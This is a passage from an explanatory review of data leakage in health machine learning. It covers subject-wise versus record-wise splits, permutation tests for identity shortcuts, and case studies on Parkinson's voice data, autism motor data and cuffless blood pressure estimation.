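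A related routine, StratifiedGroupKFold, produced ten different divisions with its own shuffling option turned on. The AUC averaged 0.780 across the folds of the single GroupKFold division and 0.723 over the ten StratifiedGroupKFold divisions. The GroupKFold result could itself vary between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the order in which a computer handled people with equal numbers of recordings. Researchers can catch repeats that reuse the same division by saving the list of people in each fold and checking that it changes.

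### Leaks that a subject-wise split does not stop

A subject-wise split relies on the codes that identify people. If someone appears under two codes, the software treats them as two people and may put their data in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues found such duplicate codes in OpenWatch, a public dataset of hand gestures recorded with smartwatches. They searched for identical files and found that 50 participant codes belonged to only 43 people. Another 35 codes held artificial participants, all mirror images of real ones.

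The dataset's original split had participant 46 in the training set and a copy, labelled 48, in the test set. Every model that Li and colleagues trained did best on participant 48, with 88% to 100% of clips correct, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five people in the test set. The copy supplied only eight of the 99 test clips, so removing it changed the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.02. The effect could be much larger in a dataset with more duplicates or a smaller test set. The opposite mistake, giving two people the same code, does not cause this leak, because both people then end up on the same side of the split.

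Data can also leak during preparation, when researchers often rescale features or discard the less useful ones. If they do this on the whole dataset, the test people influence the model even though none of their records are in the training set. Choosing features by their relationship to the label is especially risky. With thousands of features and a few dozen people, some features will match the diagnoses by chance, and a selection that uses everyone's diagnosis will favour those that also match in the test set.

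Datta and Miranda Soberanis analysed blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. They selected the 50 measurements that differed most between Parkinson's patients and controls. When they used everyone's data for the selection, the AUC was 0.998. When they repeated the selection using only the training data in each fold, it was 0.711. Each person had only one sample, so subject overlap did not cause the difference.

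They found no such inflation when they selected measurements by how much they varied, without using the diagnoses, and concluded that such filtering is harmless. The risk is probably small, but this result is weak evidence for that. The model they used performed at chance either way, and with 1,000 measurements its regularisation had reduced every coefficient to zero, so it ignored its inputs and could not benefit from a leak.

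Data cleaning that looks routine can also affect test results. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* reports an AUC of 0.995 from an early analysis that corrected for differences between groups of patients using all the data, including the test folds. The main analysis fitted the correction on the training folds only.

The study of hopping has a possible leak of this kind. Karbalaie and colleagues started with 624 features per hop, tested them against the fear labels, ranked those that passed and kept ten, all before cross-validation. They ranked the features on pooled data, and if the pool included all 72 people, each test person's label helped to choose the features. They argue that using the same ten features in every fold kept test information out, but that would not prevent this leak. Even the LOSO accuracies of 0.63 to 0.69 may then be too high.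 The gap between record-wise and subject-wise scores is harder to explain this way, since both used the same features.

The safe rule is to fit every step that learns from data on the training people only, then apply it unchanged to the test people. Rescaling each recording by its own average doesn't need to be fitted on the training people, because it uses no data from anyone else. Li and colleagues do this for every window, and a device could do the same for a new user.

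Self-supervised pretraining can cause a newer kind of leak. A model first learns from a large amount of unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden stretches of a signal, and developers then adapt it to a task with a smaller labelled dataset. Even if they split the labelled data correctly, they may test on people whose recordings were in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues distinguish this leak, in which the model trains on the test people's signals, from ordinary subject leakage, in which it also trains on their labels. They state that both inflate scores, although they did not measure how much the pretraining leak inflates them.

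Test subjects can easily end up in the pretraining data by accident. An early version of one research team's pretraining collection contained recordings from all five people in the team's gesture test. The team removed every test dataset from the final collection, but could not rule out that some people had taken part in two datasets from the same research group, because each dataset had its own anonymous codes. Anyone who downloads a pretrained model has the same problem and needs at least a list of the datasets used to pretrain it.

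Sometimes researchers accept that the same people appear in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues split the data by recording session for three tasks that estimate body movement, and all 82 people in the test sessions also appear in training. Splitting by person would have removed 31% of the training sessions. They state that the results apply to new recordings of people already in the training data.

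They also checked whether this overlap affected their conclusion that training on one movement task helps with another. When they gave each task a separate third of the people, five of the six improvements remained, at about half their original size. The smaller training sets may explain part of that drop.

### Signs of leakage in a published paper

Readers can sometimes spot a bad split without access to the data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines a 2021 paper by Liu and Szirányi on recognising gestures from a drone. Liu and Szirányi used software to locate 18 body joints in each video frame and a neural network to recognise ten gestures from them, and reported about 99% accuracy.

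The size of the test set is the strongest evidence that the same people appeared in both training and testing. The dataset contained six people, and Liu and Szirányi used 90% of it for training and 10% for testing. If everyone contributed about equally, each person would account for about 17% of the data, so a 10% test set could not include all of even one person's data. Varga calls overlap mathematically unavoidable, which is slightly too strong, because one person could have supplied just 10% of the frames. But if Liu and Szirányi had tested on a single person, they would probably have mentioned it.

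Varga also points to the confusion matrix, a table of true against predicted labels, which showed almost no errors for any gesture. People perform gestures differently, and joint positions estimated from video are noisy, so a model would probably confuse some gestures when tested on a new person. Near-perfect scores are a reason to look closely at the split, but they could also mean the task was easy.

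The training curves are more ambiguous. Test accuracy rose together with training accuracy and was slightly higher, whereas models usually do worse on new people. But Keras, the software library that Liu and Szirányi used, averages training accuracy over a full pass through the data, while the network is still improving, and measures test accuracy at the end of the pass. Test accuracy can therefore be higher early in training even when no person appears in both sets. The two curves also stayed together near 100%, which is a stronger sign that the sets shared people.

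If the split was random, the network could have scored higher by matching test frames to nearly identical neighbouring frames in the training set, as well as by using learned patterns in how each person moves. Readers cannot separate these two effects using the published results.

In the follow-up *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave the drone paper to six AI language models, and all six flagged its training and test sets as not independent. Varga treats this as supporting evidence, not proof. The prompt was specifically about data leakage, and the study had no comparison paper with a clean split, so the result does not show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

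Varga did not rerun the experiment, so the accuracy of Liu and Szirányi's network on a seventh person remains unknown. Their paper would have been much easier to judge if it had listed which people were in the test set.

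## Permutation tests for whether a model relies on identity

An identity classifier can show that a shortcut would work on a set of recordings, but not that a diagnostic model's score depends on it. To test for that dependence, researchers can shuffle the diagnosis labels between people, retrain the model and check how well it still scores.

### Turning identities into diagnoses

With their depression data, from 33 patients and 30 healthy controls, Ugail and colleagues took the identity classifier one step further. They trained a classifier to recognise the 63 people from two-second EEG segments, without giving it any diagnoses. Only afterwards did they convert its guesses about identity into diagnoses, using each person's known group. They compared the result with a logistic regression trained on the diagnoses in the usual way:

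| Method | AUC per segment | AUC per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, record-wise split | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| Logistic regression, subject-wise split | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Identity classifier, converted to diagnoses | not reported | 1.000 |

A model can therefore get a perfect record-wise score on these recordings without learning anything about depression, though the match does not prove that the logistic regression relied on identity. Its subject-wise score of 0.959 shows that most of its ability to separate the two groups carried over to people it had not trained on, which leaves only a 0.041 difference to be explained by identity leakage.

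Over ten repeats, the AUC per segment had a standard deviation of 0.0004 with the record-wise split and 0.045 with the subject-wise split. A reader who took the smaller spread as a sign of reliability would wrongly trust the record-wise result.

### Shuffling diagnoses between people

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, test the diagnostic model itself. Their method, subject-block permutation, works as follows:

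1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, and keep this split throughout.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. All of a person's records receive that person's new diagnosis, in both sets.
3. Train a new model on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score it on the test records, counting the shuffled diagnoses as correct.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, and collect the scores.
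6. Train and score the model once with the real diagnoses, and compare that score with the collection.

Their illustration has eight people, four of them patients, with two records each. One record per person goes into the training set and the other into the test set. The first shuffle relabels subjects 2 and 3 from patients to controls and subjects 5 and 8 from controls to patients, while the other four keep their original labels. Both of subject 5's records are now labelled "patient", so a model that matches the test record to subject 5's training record will be scored as correct, although subject 5 is healthy.

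Shuffling the labels of individual records would not show whether a model relies on identity. It breaks the link between each person and their label, so recognising people no longer helps and the scores on shuffled labels centre on chance. A score on the true labels that came entirely from recognising people would then look highly significant.

The same problem arises with any group of similar records, as Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) found in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*. They tried to tell from EEG whether someone was looking at a digit or a letter. Results were significant in 16 of 38 sessions when they shuffled the labels of individual records, but in 11 when they kept a common label for all records of the same digit or letter.

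### What the shuffled scores measure

Diagnoses shuffled at random among people have no systematic connection with the disease. A model can still predict them well in a record-wise test because the training set contains other records from the test people, with the same shuffled labels. The amount by which its scores exceed chance therefore measures how much the model can gain from identity on these data. With a subject-wise split, recognising people does not help, so scores on the shuffled diagnoses centre on an AUC of about 0.5.

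A model trained on the real diagnoses can use both identity and signs of the disease. If it reaches an AUC of 0.95, that is not evidence that it detects the disease if models trained on shuffled diagnoses also reach about 0.95. Only a score in the upper tail of the scores from shuffled diagnoses shows that the real diagnoses match the signals better than arbitrary ones do.

In the preprint *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), Chaibub Neto and colleagues checked the method on simulated data from 20 people, using 10,000 shuffles:

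| What differs in the simulation | Real AUC, record-wise | Shuffled scores at least as high | Real AUC, subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's records resemble those just before and after; no disease effect | 0.80 | 30% | 0.57 |
| Each person has their own average; no disease effect | 0.89 | 47% | 0.43 |
| Neighbouring records are alike, and there is a disease effect | 0.97 | none | 0.95 |
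| Disease effect only | 0.99 | none | 0.96 |

In the second row, each person's records are independent of each other and only the averages differ between people, as in Little's mixture model. The record-wise AUC was 0.89, and the test correctly showed that this was due to identity.

In the last row, patients and controls differed only through the disease, yet the median shuffled AUC was 0.55 instead of 0.5. The disease makes people partly recognisable because it separates patients' records from controls'. Some shuffles also happen to give most patients one label and most controls the other, which lets the model use real signs of the disease to predict the made-up diagnoses. A shuffled score slightly above chance therefore does not prove that the model has learned anything unrelated to the disease.

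Jamalabadi and colleagues used real brain recordings to test a widely accepted effect, that seeing a face and seeing a house activate different brain regions. Ten people looked at faces and ten others looked at houses, so the label was fixed for each person, like a trait. A linear classifier was 82.4% accurate. When the researchers shuffled labels between people, average accuracy was still 78.5%, and 90% of the shuffled scores lay between 74.6% and 82.2%. The real score was just significant (p < 0.045). It was only about 4 percentage points above the shuffled average, so comparing it with the usual chance level of 50% would have wrongly credited the pictures with 32 points.

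Those four points are also a poor measure of the effect's size, because a real effect has less room to raise the score when identity already makes it high. In simulations, Jamalabadi and colleagues found that the test was slightly too cautious when differences between people were much larger than differences between classes. The shuffled scores show whether a record-wise model has learned something beyond identity, but estimating its accuracy on new people still requires a subject-wise test.

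### A direct test for identity

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether the model recognises people, based on the median of the shuffled scores. To find what this median would be without identity information, they shuffle the records' features across the whole dataset, so that a person's label no longer goes with that person's signals. They then repeat the diagnosis shuffles and take the median again. With 1,000 feature shuffles and 300 diagnosis shuffles for each, this means training 300,000 models.

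For the AUC there is a shortcut. If a model's scores have nothing to do with the labels, and no two scores are equal, its AUC on a test set of n independent records approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance

φ² = (n + 1) / (12 × n_p × n_c)

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of records from patients and controls. For 1,100 test records, half from patients, φ is about 0.017. A median shuffled AUC of 0.95 would be some 26 standard deviations above chance, and the full test would be unnecessary. The shortcut can miss weak effects. In the simulation with only a disease effect, it gave 0.16, while the full test clearly detected that the shuffled scores were above chance.

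The preprint recommends testing for identity first and using a record-wise split if the test finds none. This advice has little practical use for trait labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues could not think of a way to simulate a disease effect without also making people partly recognisable, and they expect identity confounding to be common in digital health data. A researcher who can choose the split should hold out whole people from the start. The permutation test is more useful for auditing an existing record-wise result.

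### How many ways there are to assign the labels

The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If b of B random shuffles reach the real score, the usual formula is:

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The ones added in (b + 1)/(B + 1) count the real labelling as one of the possibilities. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used b/B, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that an exact p-value cannot be zero, because a full list of labellings always includes the real one, and that b/B usually understates the exact p-value by about 1/B.

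Running more shuffles cannot make up for a shortage of people. With eight people in two equal groups, there are only 70 ways to choose which four are the patients:

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

The real labelling is one of the 70, so p cannot be below 1/70, or 0.014. The smallest possible p is usually twice that, 2/70 or 0.029, because swapping "patient" and "control" for everyone gives a different labelling but the same classification problem. A model that treats the two classes alike will get the same AUC on both, so at least two of the 70 labellings, including the real one, produce the real score. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if the shuffles are drawn without such equivalent repeats.

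Adding people quickly increases the number of labellings: 11 patients and 11 controls allow 705,432.

Jamalabadi and colleagues use only shuffles in which each new group contains equal numbers from both original groups, so that no shuffle resembles the real labelling by chance. With four people per group, 36 of the 70 labellings meet this condition, but they come in mirror-image pairs, so only 18 are distinct. With six people per group there are 200 distinct ones, and they consider six per group enough to reach p-values of about 0.01. However, the restriction excludes the real labelling from the draw, and the usual proof that the p-value is exact depends on its being included.

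Each shuffle must also repeat every step that used the labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* demonstrates this for subject-wise scores, using simulated data from 40 people with no real effect. In each simulation, the analysis chose the best of eight candidate models. When the shuffles retrained only the chosen model, the test gave a false positive in 24% of simulations, against an intended 5%. Repeating the whole search in every shuffle reduced this to 4%. These rates are rough, since they come from 25 to 30 simulations. The chosen model scored well partly because it was the best of eight, so its score should be compared with the best of eight scores on shuffled labels.

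### Parkinson's disease from voice and tapping

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied their test to mPower, a study in which thousands of volunteers with and without Parkinson's disease did short tasks on their phones at home, including speaking into the phone and tapping on the screen. For the smallest analysis, the researchers chose 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age, each with at least 100 records. They trained random forests on 13 voice features or 41 tapping features, using a random half of the records as the training set.

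The voice model had a high AUC of 0.952 for detecting Parkinson's disease. With shuffled diagnoses, the median AUC was 0.954, and 58% of the shuffled scores were at least as high as the real one, so the model predicted arbitrary diagnoses as well as real ones. When the researchers held out whole people instead, the model still showed no sign of detecting the disease (p = 0.72).

The tapping model also gained a great deal from identity, but its real score was in the upper tail of the shuffled scores (p = 0.014), so it had apparently learned something about the disease too. The subject-wise result was weaker evidence for the same conclusion (p = 0.055), and it varied widely over 30 random splits, as expected with 11 people in each half.

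The researchers then repeated the analysis with more people:

| Task | People in the three analyses | Minimum records per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 22, 42, 240 | 100, 50, 10 |
| Tapping | 22, about 50, 290 | 100, 50, 10 |

The shuffled scores fell as the groups grew, though for voice they were still high with 240 people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute the fall to individuals being harder to pick out in a larger group. But the larger groups also had fewer records per person, and a model with five training records from someone has less to recognise them by than one with fifty. The comparison does not separate these two causes.

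The larger groups also helped the tapping model detect the disease in new people. The subject-wise p-values fell markedly with 290 people, which suggests that the result with 22 was weak partly because the model had too few people to learn from. To that extent, Little's underfitting argument was right about tapping, but it does not explain the voice model's AUC of 0.95 on random diagnoses.

For voice, even models trained on 120 people did not detect the disease in others. This may be due more to these recordings than to voices in general, since Datta and Miranda Soberanis found a subject-wise AUC of about 0.7 on a different set in their audit. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that background noise and the distance between mouth and phone could help identify people who recorded themselves at home. They also applied their test to the 195 recordings from 32 people used in the audit and to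 1,040 recordings from 40 people, and the shuffled scores were well above chance in both sets.

### Grasping movements in autism

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues combined most of these tests in one experiment in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021). Twenty autistic children and 20 typically developing children reached for a bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or pass it to someone. The groups were similar in age, sex, height and IQ. Cameras tracked markers on the hand, and the researchers computed the wrist's speed, acceleration, jerk and height, and the opening of the grip, at regular points in each reach. Each child contributed 40 movements, for a total of 1,600.

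The main classifier was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between groups. The researchers averaged its scores over each child's movements to reach one decision per child:

| Test | Children classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Record-wise split | 40 of 40 (1.00) |
| Subject-wise split | 30 of 40 (0.75) |
| New children, settings tuned record-wise | 23 of 40 (0.58) |

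A separate classifier identified the children perfectly from their movements, so the autism classifier could have used identity as a shortcut. To test whether it did, Cavallo and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses between children 100 times. With a record-wise split, every shuffled score was above 0.5, and the real score of 1.00 was not significantly higher (p = 0.17). With a subject-wise split, the shuffled scores centred on about 0.5, and the real score of 0.75 was significantly higher (p = 0.01, about the lowest value that 100 shuffles can give).

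Cavallo and colleagues conclude that the record-wise classifier learned to recognise individual children, not differences between the groups. The high scores on shuffled labels are strong evidence that it recognised individuals, but the p-value of 0.17 is weak evidence that it learned no group differences. Accuracy cannot exceed 1.00, so this p-value means that about 17 of the 100 shuffles matched the real score by classifying all 40 children "correctly". With that many perfect shuffles, no real score can be significant, however much the classifier has learned about autism. A measure less likely to reach its maximum on shuffled labels, such as accuracy per movement, might have given a clearer answer.

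The same figure illustrates the difference between the identity information available to a model and the identity information it uses. A model that recognised every child perfectly could have scored perfectly in every shuffle, but the autism classifier did so in only about a sixth of them.

The experiment on tuning is better evidence that record-wise methods favoured the wrong kind of model. Cavallo and colleagues always tested on a child who was not in the training data, but they chose the classifier's settings using either record-wise or subject-wise tests within the training group. Subject-wise tuning gave 0.75. Record-wise tuning gave 0.58, which was significantly worse (p = 0.023) and not significantly above chance (p = 0.11). For one autistic child, record-wise tuning reduced the movements classified correctly from 30 of 40 to 17, which changed the decision.

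A likely explanation is that the classifier's settings control how far the influence of each training movement extends. Settings with a short range help recognise a child from their own earlier movements, so they score best in a record-wise comparison, but they are of little use for a child whose movements are not in the training set. The record-wise split therefore led the researchers to a worse model, although it did not inflate the final score because the test children were new.

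Training on more children improved accuracy only when the test children were new. Record-wise accuracy was perfect with 4, 10, 20 and 39 children. Subject-wise accuracy was at chance with 4 and 10 children, reached 0.61 with 20 and rose further with 39. Cavallo and colleagues take this as a sign that subject-wise accuracy would be higher still in a larger study.

When each kind of reach was classified separately with a subject-wise split, accuracy was 0.83 for passing the bottle, 0.68 for pouring and 0.60 for putting it in the box, and the last was not significantly above chance. If the classifier had relied on a fixed bodily difference between the groups, such as hand size, it should have worked about equally well for all three. The uneven accuracy is therefore mild evidence that the classifier detected a difference in how the children plan movements. With 20 children per group, though,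 some of the variation between the three figures is probably due to chance.

### Labels that change within a person

Subject-block permutation requires each person to have a single label, so it does not apply directly to activities, seizures or symptoms that come and go. For these cases, Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest restricted permutations, which allow only certain labels to be exchanged, but they leave the details to future work.

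One option is to shuffle the labels within each person. Suppose that 90% of one patient's records show severe symptoms and 90% of another's show mild ones. A model that recognises the patient and returns their usual state will be 90% accurate. Shuffling within each patient preserves these proportions, so the shuffled scores can still reach about 90%, and a model that detects severity has to beat that. If records come from continuous episodes, such as a walk or a seizure, the shuffle has to move whole episodes. Otherwise it destroys the resemblance between neighbouring records, and the shuffled scores no longer include the advantage the model gains from it.

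Such a test would still not measure how much a model benefits from training on the test person's own labelled examples of each activity, because shuffling within the person makes those examples useless.

*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) uses a related shuffle to test whether models recognise the video someone is watching instead of the emotion it causes. One of its datasets contains 123 people who each watched 28 clips. The study treats each person's EEG during one clip as a block with a single label, and shuffles the training labels among these blocks. It then subtracts the result with shuffled labels from the result with real labels, assuming the bias is the same size whether or not there is a real signal. Jamalabadi and colleagues' simulations suggest this assumption can fail when differences between blocks are large.

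### Traits that go with the diagnosis

A real score that beats the shuffled ones shows that the model's predictions are related to the true diagnoses, but not that the disease is the reason. In the full mPower data, the controls were younger than the patients. A model that estimated age from voice or tapping speed would therefore predict the real diagnoses fairly well, but not the shuffled ones, since shuffling breaks the connection between diagnosis and age. It would pass the test without detecting the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched patients and controls by age for this reason, and used only men because few women had contributed enough records.

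Holding out whole people does not solve this problem either, as Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) stress in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*. Ugail and colleagues' significant permutation result for depression has the same limitation. None of their 200 person-level shuffles reached the real score (p < 0.005). They do not state which split they used, but it was probably subject-wise, since with a record-wise split the shuffled scores would probably have come close to 1.000 too. If so, the result shows that something separates these patients from these controls in general, but it could be depression, medication or age.

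*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) reports an extreme case. Zare trained simple classifiers on features from five large networks pretrained on EEG to tell whether a recording came from a Western or a Korean dataset. The AUC was 1.000 for all five networks. With shuffled labels it averaged between 0.488 and 0.506, so the classifiers had clearly learned a real difference between the datasets. But the datasets differed in equipment, processing, population and mix of diagnoses, and shuffling the labels could not show which of these the classifiers had used. If all the patients in a study came from one hospital and all the controls from another, the same kind of difference would be mistaken for a sign of disease.

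## Predicting quantities: a person's average versus changes within the person

When the target is a number, such as blood pressure or a symptom score, a model can take an identity shortcut by recognising the person and predicting their usual value. This prediction will often be close if people differ from each other more than they vary from day to day. But the reason for monitoring a quantity is usually to track how it changes within each person.

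### Two sources of variation

As an invented example, suppose that people's average systolic blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and that each person's readings have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg around their own average. Reading j from person i is then:

y_ij = μ + a_i + w_ij

Here μ is the average of everyone, a_i is the amount by which person i's average differs from it, and w_ij is the change within the person. The total variance is 15² + 8² = 289. A model that recalls each known person's average gets a_i right and misses only w_ij, so its R² is:

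R² = 1 − 64/289 = 225/289 ≈ 0.78

The correlation between its predictions and the readings is 0.88. Yet it returns the same number whether the person is asleep or running, and for a new person it has no average to recall. Other ways of predicting give these results, if all the values follow bell curves and a person's readings vary independently:

| Prediction | R² | Average error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
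| Average of everyone | 0 | 13.6 |
| The person's own average | 0.78 | 6.4 |
| One earlier reading from the person, repeated | 0.56 | 9.0 |
| Average of everyone, plus the person's exact change | 0.22 | 12.0 |
| Average of another person, picked at random | −0.78 | 18.1 |

A model that follows every change perfectly but starts from the wrong level has an R² of only 0.22. A model that has learned to recognise individuals can do much worse than a constant prediction when it is tested on a new person, if it returns the average of someone whose data look similar (last row).

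Researchers can separate the two kinds of error. If e_ij is the error on one reading, ē_i is person i's average error, and everyone has the same number of readings, then:

mean of e_ij² = mean of ē_i² + mean of (e_ij − ē_i)²

The first term on the right is the between-person error, which comes from getting people's levels wrong. The second is the within-person error, which comes from missing their changes. The model that recalls averages has a between-person error of 0 and a within-person error of 64, while the one that follows changes from the wrong level has errors of 225 and 0, respectively.

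### Parkinson's severity from voice recordings

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, the audit that also compared splits for voice classification, includes a regression of this kind. It used 5,875 home voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, about 140 per person. The models used 16 acoustic features, age and sex to predict the total score on a standard rating scale for the disease. The main model was an elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

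| Model and split | R² | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, record-wise | 0.105 | 8.30 |
| Elastic net, subject-wise | −0.037 | 8.86 |
| Random forest, subject-wise | −0.483 | 10.53 |
| Always the training mean, subject-wise | 0 | 8.91 |

On new patients, the elastic net was no better than the mean. Its error was 9.12 points, against 8.91 for the mean (p = 0.72). Its subject-wise R² was always negative, but its exact value is uncertain because it ranged from −0.037 to −0.259 depending on how the researchers divided the patients and averaged the results.

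Age contributed most to the elastic net's predictions. Because age differs between patients but hardly changes within one, Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-wise model had largely learned to identify patients. This is plausible, but a linear model with 18 inputs cannot store 42 separate averages. It more likely picked up whatever relationship between age and severity existed among these 42 patients. A random forest could have memorised individuals much better, but the audit tested it only with no patient in both the training and test sets, so 0.105 may greatly understate what the shortcut could achieve on these data.

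A negative R² on new patients also doesn't prove that voice is useless for following a known patient. In the invented example, a model could track changes quite well and still score below zero if it got people's levels badly wrong. A home monitoring device would need to follow each patient's changes, but the audit did not report how well the predictions did this.

### Blood pressure from the pulse

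Developers of cuffless blood-pressure monitors face the same problem with more data. Many use PPG, an optical pulse signal that tracks blood volume, so their models have to infer pressure from the shape of the pulse wave. Potail and colleagues explain that this shape also depends on arterial stiffness, temperature and how firmly the sensor touches the skin.

*Exploring the Limitations of Blood Pressure Estimation Using the Photoplethysmography Signal* (Dias, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) shows two pulse recordings from one surgical patient. The pulse waves look very similar, although the patient's blood pressure was 120/75 mmHg in one recording and 150/90 mmHg in the other. In a case like this, it may be easier to identify the patient from the pulse wave than to estimate their blood pressure.

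González, Hsieh and Chen (2023), in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, compared 11 models on four public datasets. They divided each model's average error by the error of always predicting the training mean, so 100% means no better than the mean. These are the lowest systolic errors when they kept subjects apart, or tried to:

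| Dataset | People | Error of the mean (mmHg) | Lowest model error (mmHg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (intensive care) | 1,195 | 17.61 | 15.60 | 89% |
| UCI (intensive care) | unknown | 17.62 | 16.59 | 94% |
| BCG (mostly healthy) | 40 | 12.30 | 11.42 | 93% |
| PPGBP (cardiovascular patients) | 218 | 16.38 | 13.06 | 80% |

The ratio ranks the datasets differently than the raw error does. The error was much lower on BCG (11.42 mmHg) than on Sensors (15.60 mmHg), but pressures in BCG also varied less, and the model there improved less on a constant guess. The ratios make the models look slightly better than they are, because each row shows whichever of 8 to 11 models did best on the test data.

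PPGBP, the dataset with the best ratio, has one cuff reading per person, followed by three pulse recordings of 2.1 seconds. All the variation in pressure is therefore between people, so the ratio cannot come from tracking changes within a person. The models must have found something in the pulse that goes with higher pressure in general. Stiffer arteries in older people are one possible explanation.

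González and colleagues then split the segments at random, so the training set included other segments from nearly all the test subjects. All three models they tried improved on every dataset. On UCI and BCG, the ratio fell from about 92–98% to below 60% in some cases. In the invented example, a model that only recalls each person's average gets a ratio of 47%, so a model could achieve a drop of this size without following any changes within a person.

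UCI and BCG also have long runs of consecutive five-second segments, so a model could copy a test segment's blood pressure from a neighbouring segment in the training set. The benchmark does not separate the effect of this leak from the effect of subject overlap.

Even the cleaner UCI result may be too good, because the dataset has no patient codes. *End-to-end Automated Deep Neural Network Optimization for PPG-based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026), which uses the same four datasets, points out that nobody can check UCI for subject leakage. Potail and colleagues put the number of patients at 942. The dataset has 11,844 records, or about 13 per patient, so a split that keeps each record whole can still put the same patient in both the training and test sets.

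### A confirmed leak in PPG2ABP

*PPG2ABP* (2020) presents a neural network that converts the pulse signal into a full arterial pressure wave. It reports average errors of 5.73 mmHg for systolic and 3.45 mmHg for diastolic pressure on data from 942 patients. Potail and colleagues report that Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues later inspected its source code in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* (2024). The code divided overlapping 10-second windows at random between the training and test sets, so both sets contained windows from the same patients.

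González and colleagues tested a U-Net, the type of network PPG2ABP is based on, on data from the same source. When no record was split between training and testing, its systolic and diastolic errors were 16.93 and 7.88 mmHg, compared with 17.62 and 8.55 mmHg for always predicting the training mean. Their windows and processing differed from those of PPG2ABP, so leakage may not explain the entire gap between PPG2ABP's systolic error of 5.73 mmHg and the U-Net's 16.93. Still, the U-Net's systolic error was only 4% lower than that of the training mean, which gives little reason to expect an error as low as 5.73 mmHg in new patients.

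Potail and colleagues place PPG2ABP on the second step of a four-step ladder of evidence for blood-pressure devices. They also compare it with five other studies. The two with systolic errors of about 2 mmHg do not report whether they used different subjects for training and testing. A study of 510 patients that left out one patient at a time had an error of 9.43 mmHg.

### Two meanings of calibration

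According to González and colleagues, some researchers have treated including test subjects in the training data as a form of personalisation or calibration. Ha and colleagues note that blood-pressure researchers currently define leakage as test samples appearing in the training set. Under that definition, using different samples from the same person in both sets doesn't count as leakage.

Other researchers exclude the test person from training, then calibrate the finished model on that person's cuff readings, as a user would. The two procedures need different amounts of data, so a "calibrated" error means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

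Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained five networks on PulseDB, a large collection of recordings from surgical and intensive-care patients. Their calibrated test has the same patients in the training and test sets. The best network gave these average errors:

| Test | Systolic (mmHg) | Diastolic (mmHg) |
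|---|---|---|
| Patients also in the training set ("calibrated") | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| New patients from PulseDB | 13.9 | 8.5 |
| New people from four other datasets | 10.0 to 18.6 | 5.9 to 10.3 |

Given the spread of pressures in PulseDB, always guessing the average would give a systolic error of roughly 15 to 18 mmHg. The network therefore seems to have learned something that applies to new patients, though less than the figure of 9.0 suggests. On the four other datasets, which González and colleagues also used, predicting the mean gave errors of 12.3 to 17.6 mmHg, so an error of 18.6 is worse than predicting the mean on any of them. Moulaeifard and colleagues found that errors depended strongly on how far the pressures in the test dataset differed from those in training, as expected if a model relies on the typical values in its training data.

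In *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026) used only healthy adults with normal blood pressure. They gave their networks each person's age, sex and body mass index, which cut the best network's error by 23%, to 4.75 mmHg systolic and 2.90 mmHg diastolic. These inputs stay fixed during a recording, so they cannot show a change in pressure, but together they can help identify a person. A real link between age and blood pressure could carry over to new people, but any gain from recognising people in the training data would not.

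Mathew and colleagues describe their best network's accuracy as comparable to the numerical limits of a medical standard, which requires a mean error below 5 mmHg and a standard deviation below 8 mmHg. Those limits are easy to approach in such a uniform group. Diastolic pressure in the calibrated test set had a standard deviation of 5.6 mmHg, so a program that always returned the average would meet them without using any sensor data. The same program would narrowly fail for systolic pressure, which had a standard deviation of 8.9 mmHg.

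The benchmark's stated total of 1,103 people may also be too high. That figure is the sum of 529 people in the training set, 512 in the calibrated test and 62 in the calibration-free test. If the calibrated test reuses people from the training set, as its name implies, the benchmark has about 591 people.

### Beating the calibration reading

Once a model has a cuff reading from the user, the mean of other people is too easy a baseline to beat, because the user could assume that their pressure has not changed. In the invented example, repeating one earlier reading gives an R² of 0.56 without a sensor. *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* describes predicting absolute pressure as harder than predicting change since calibration.

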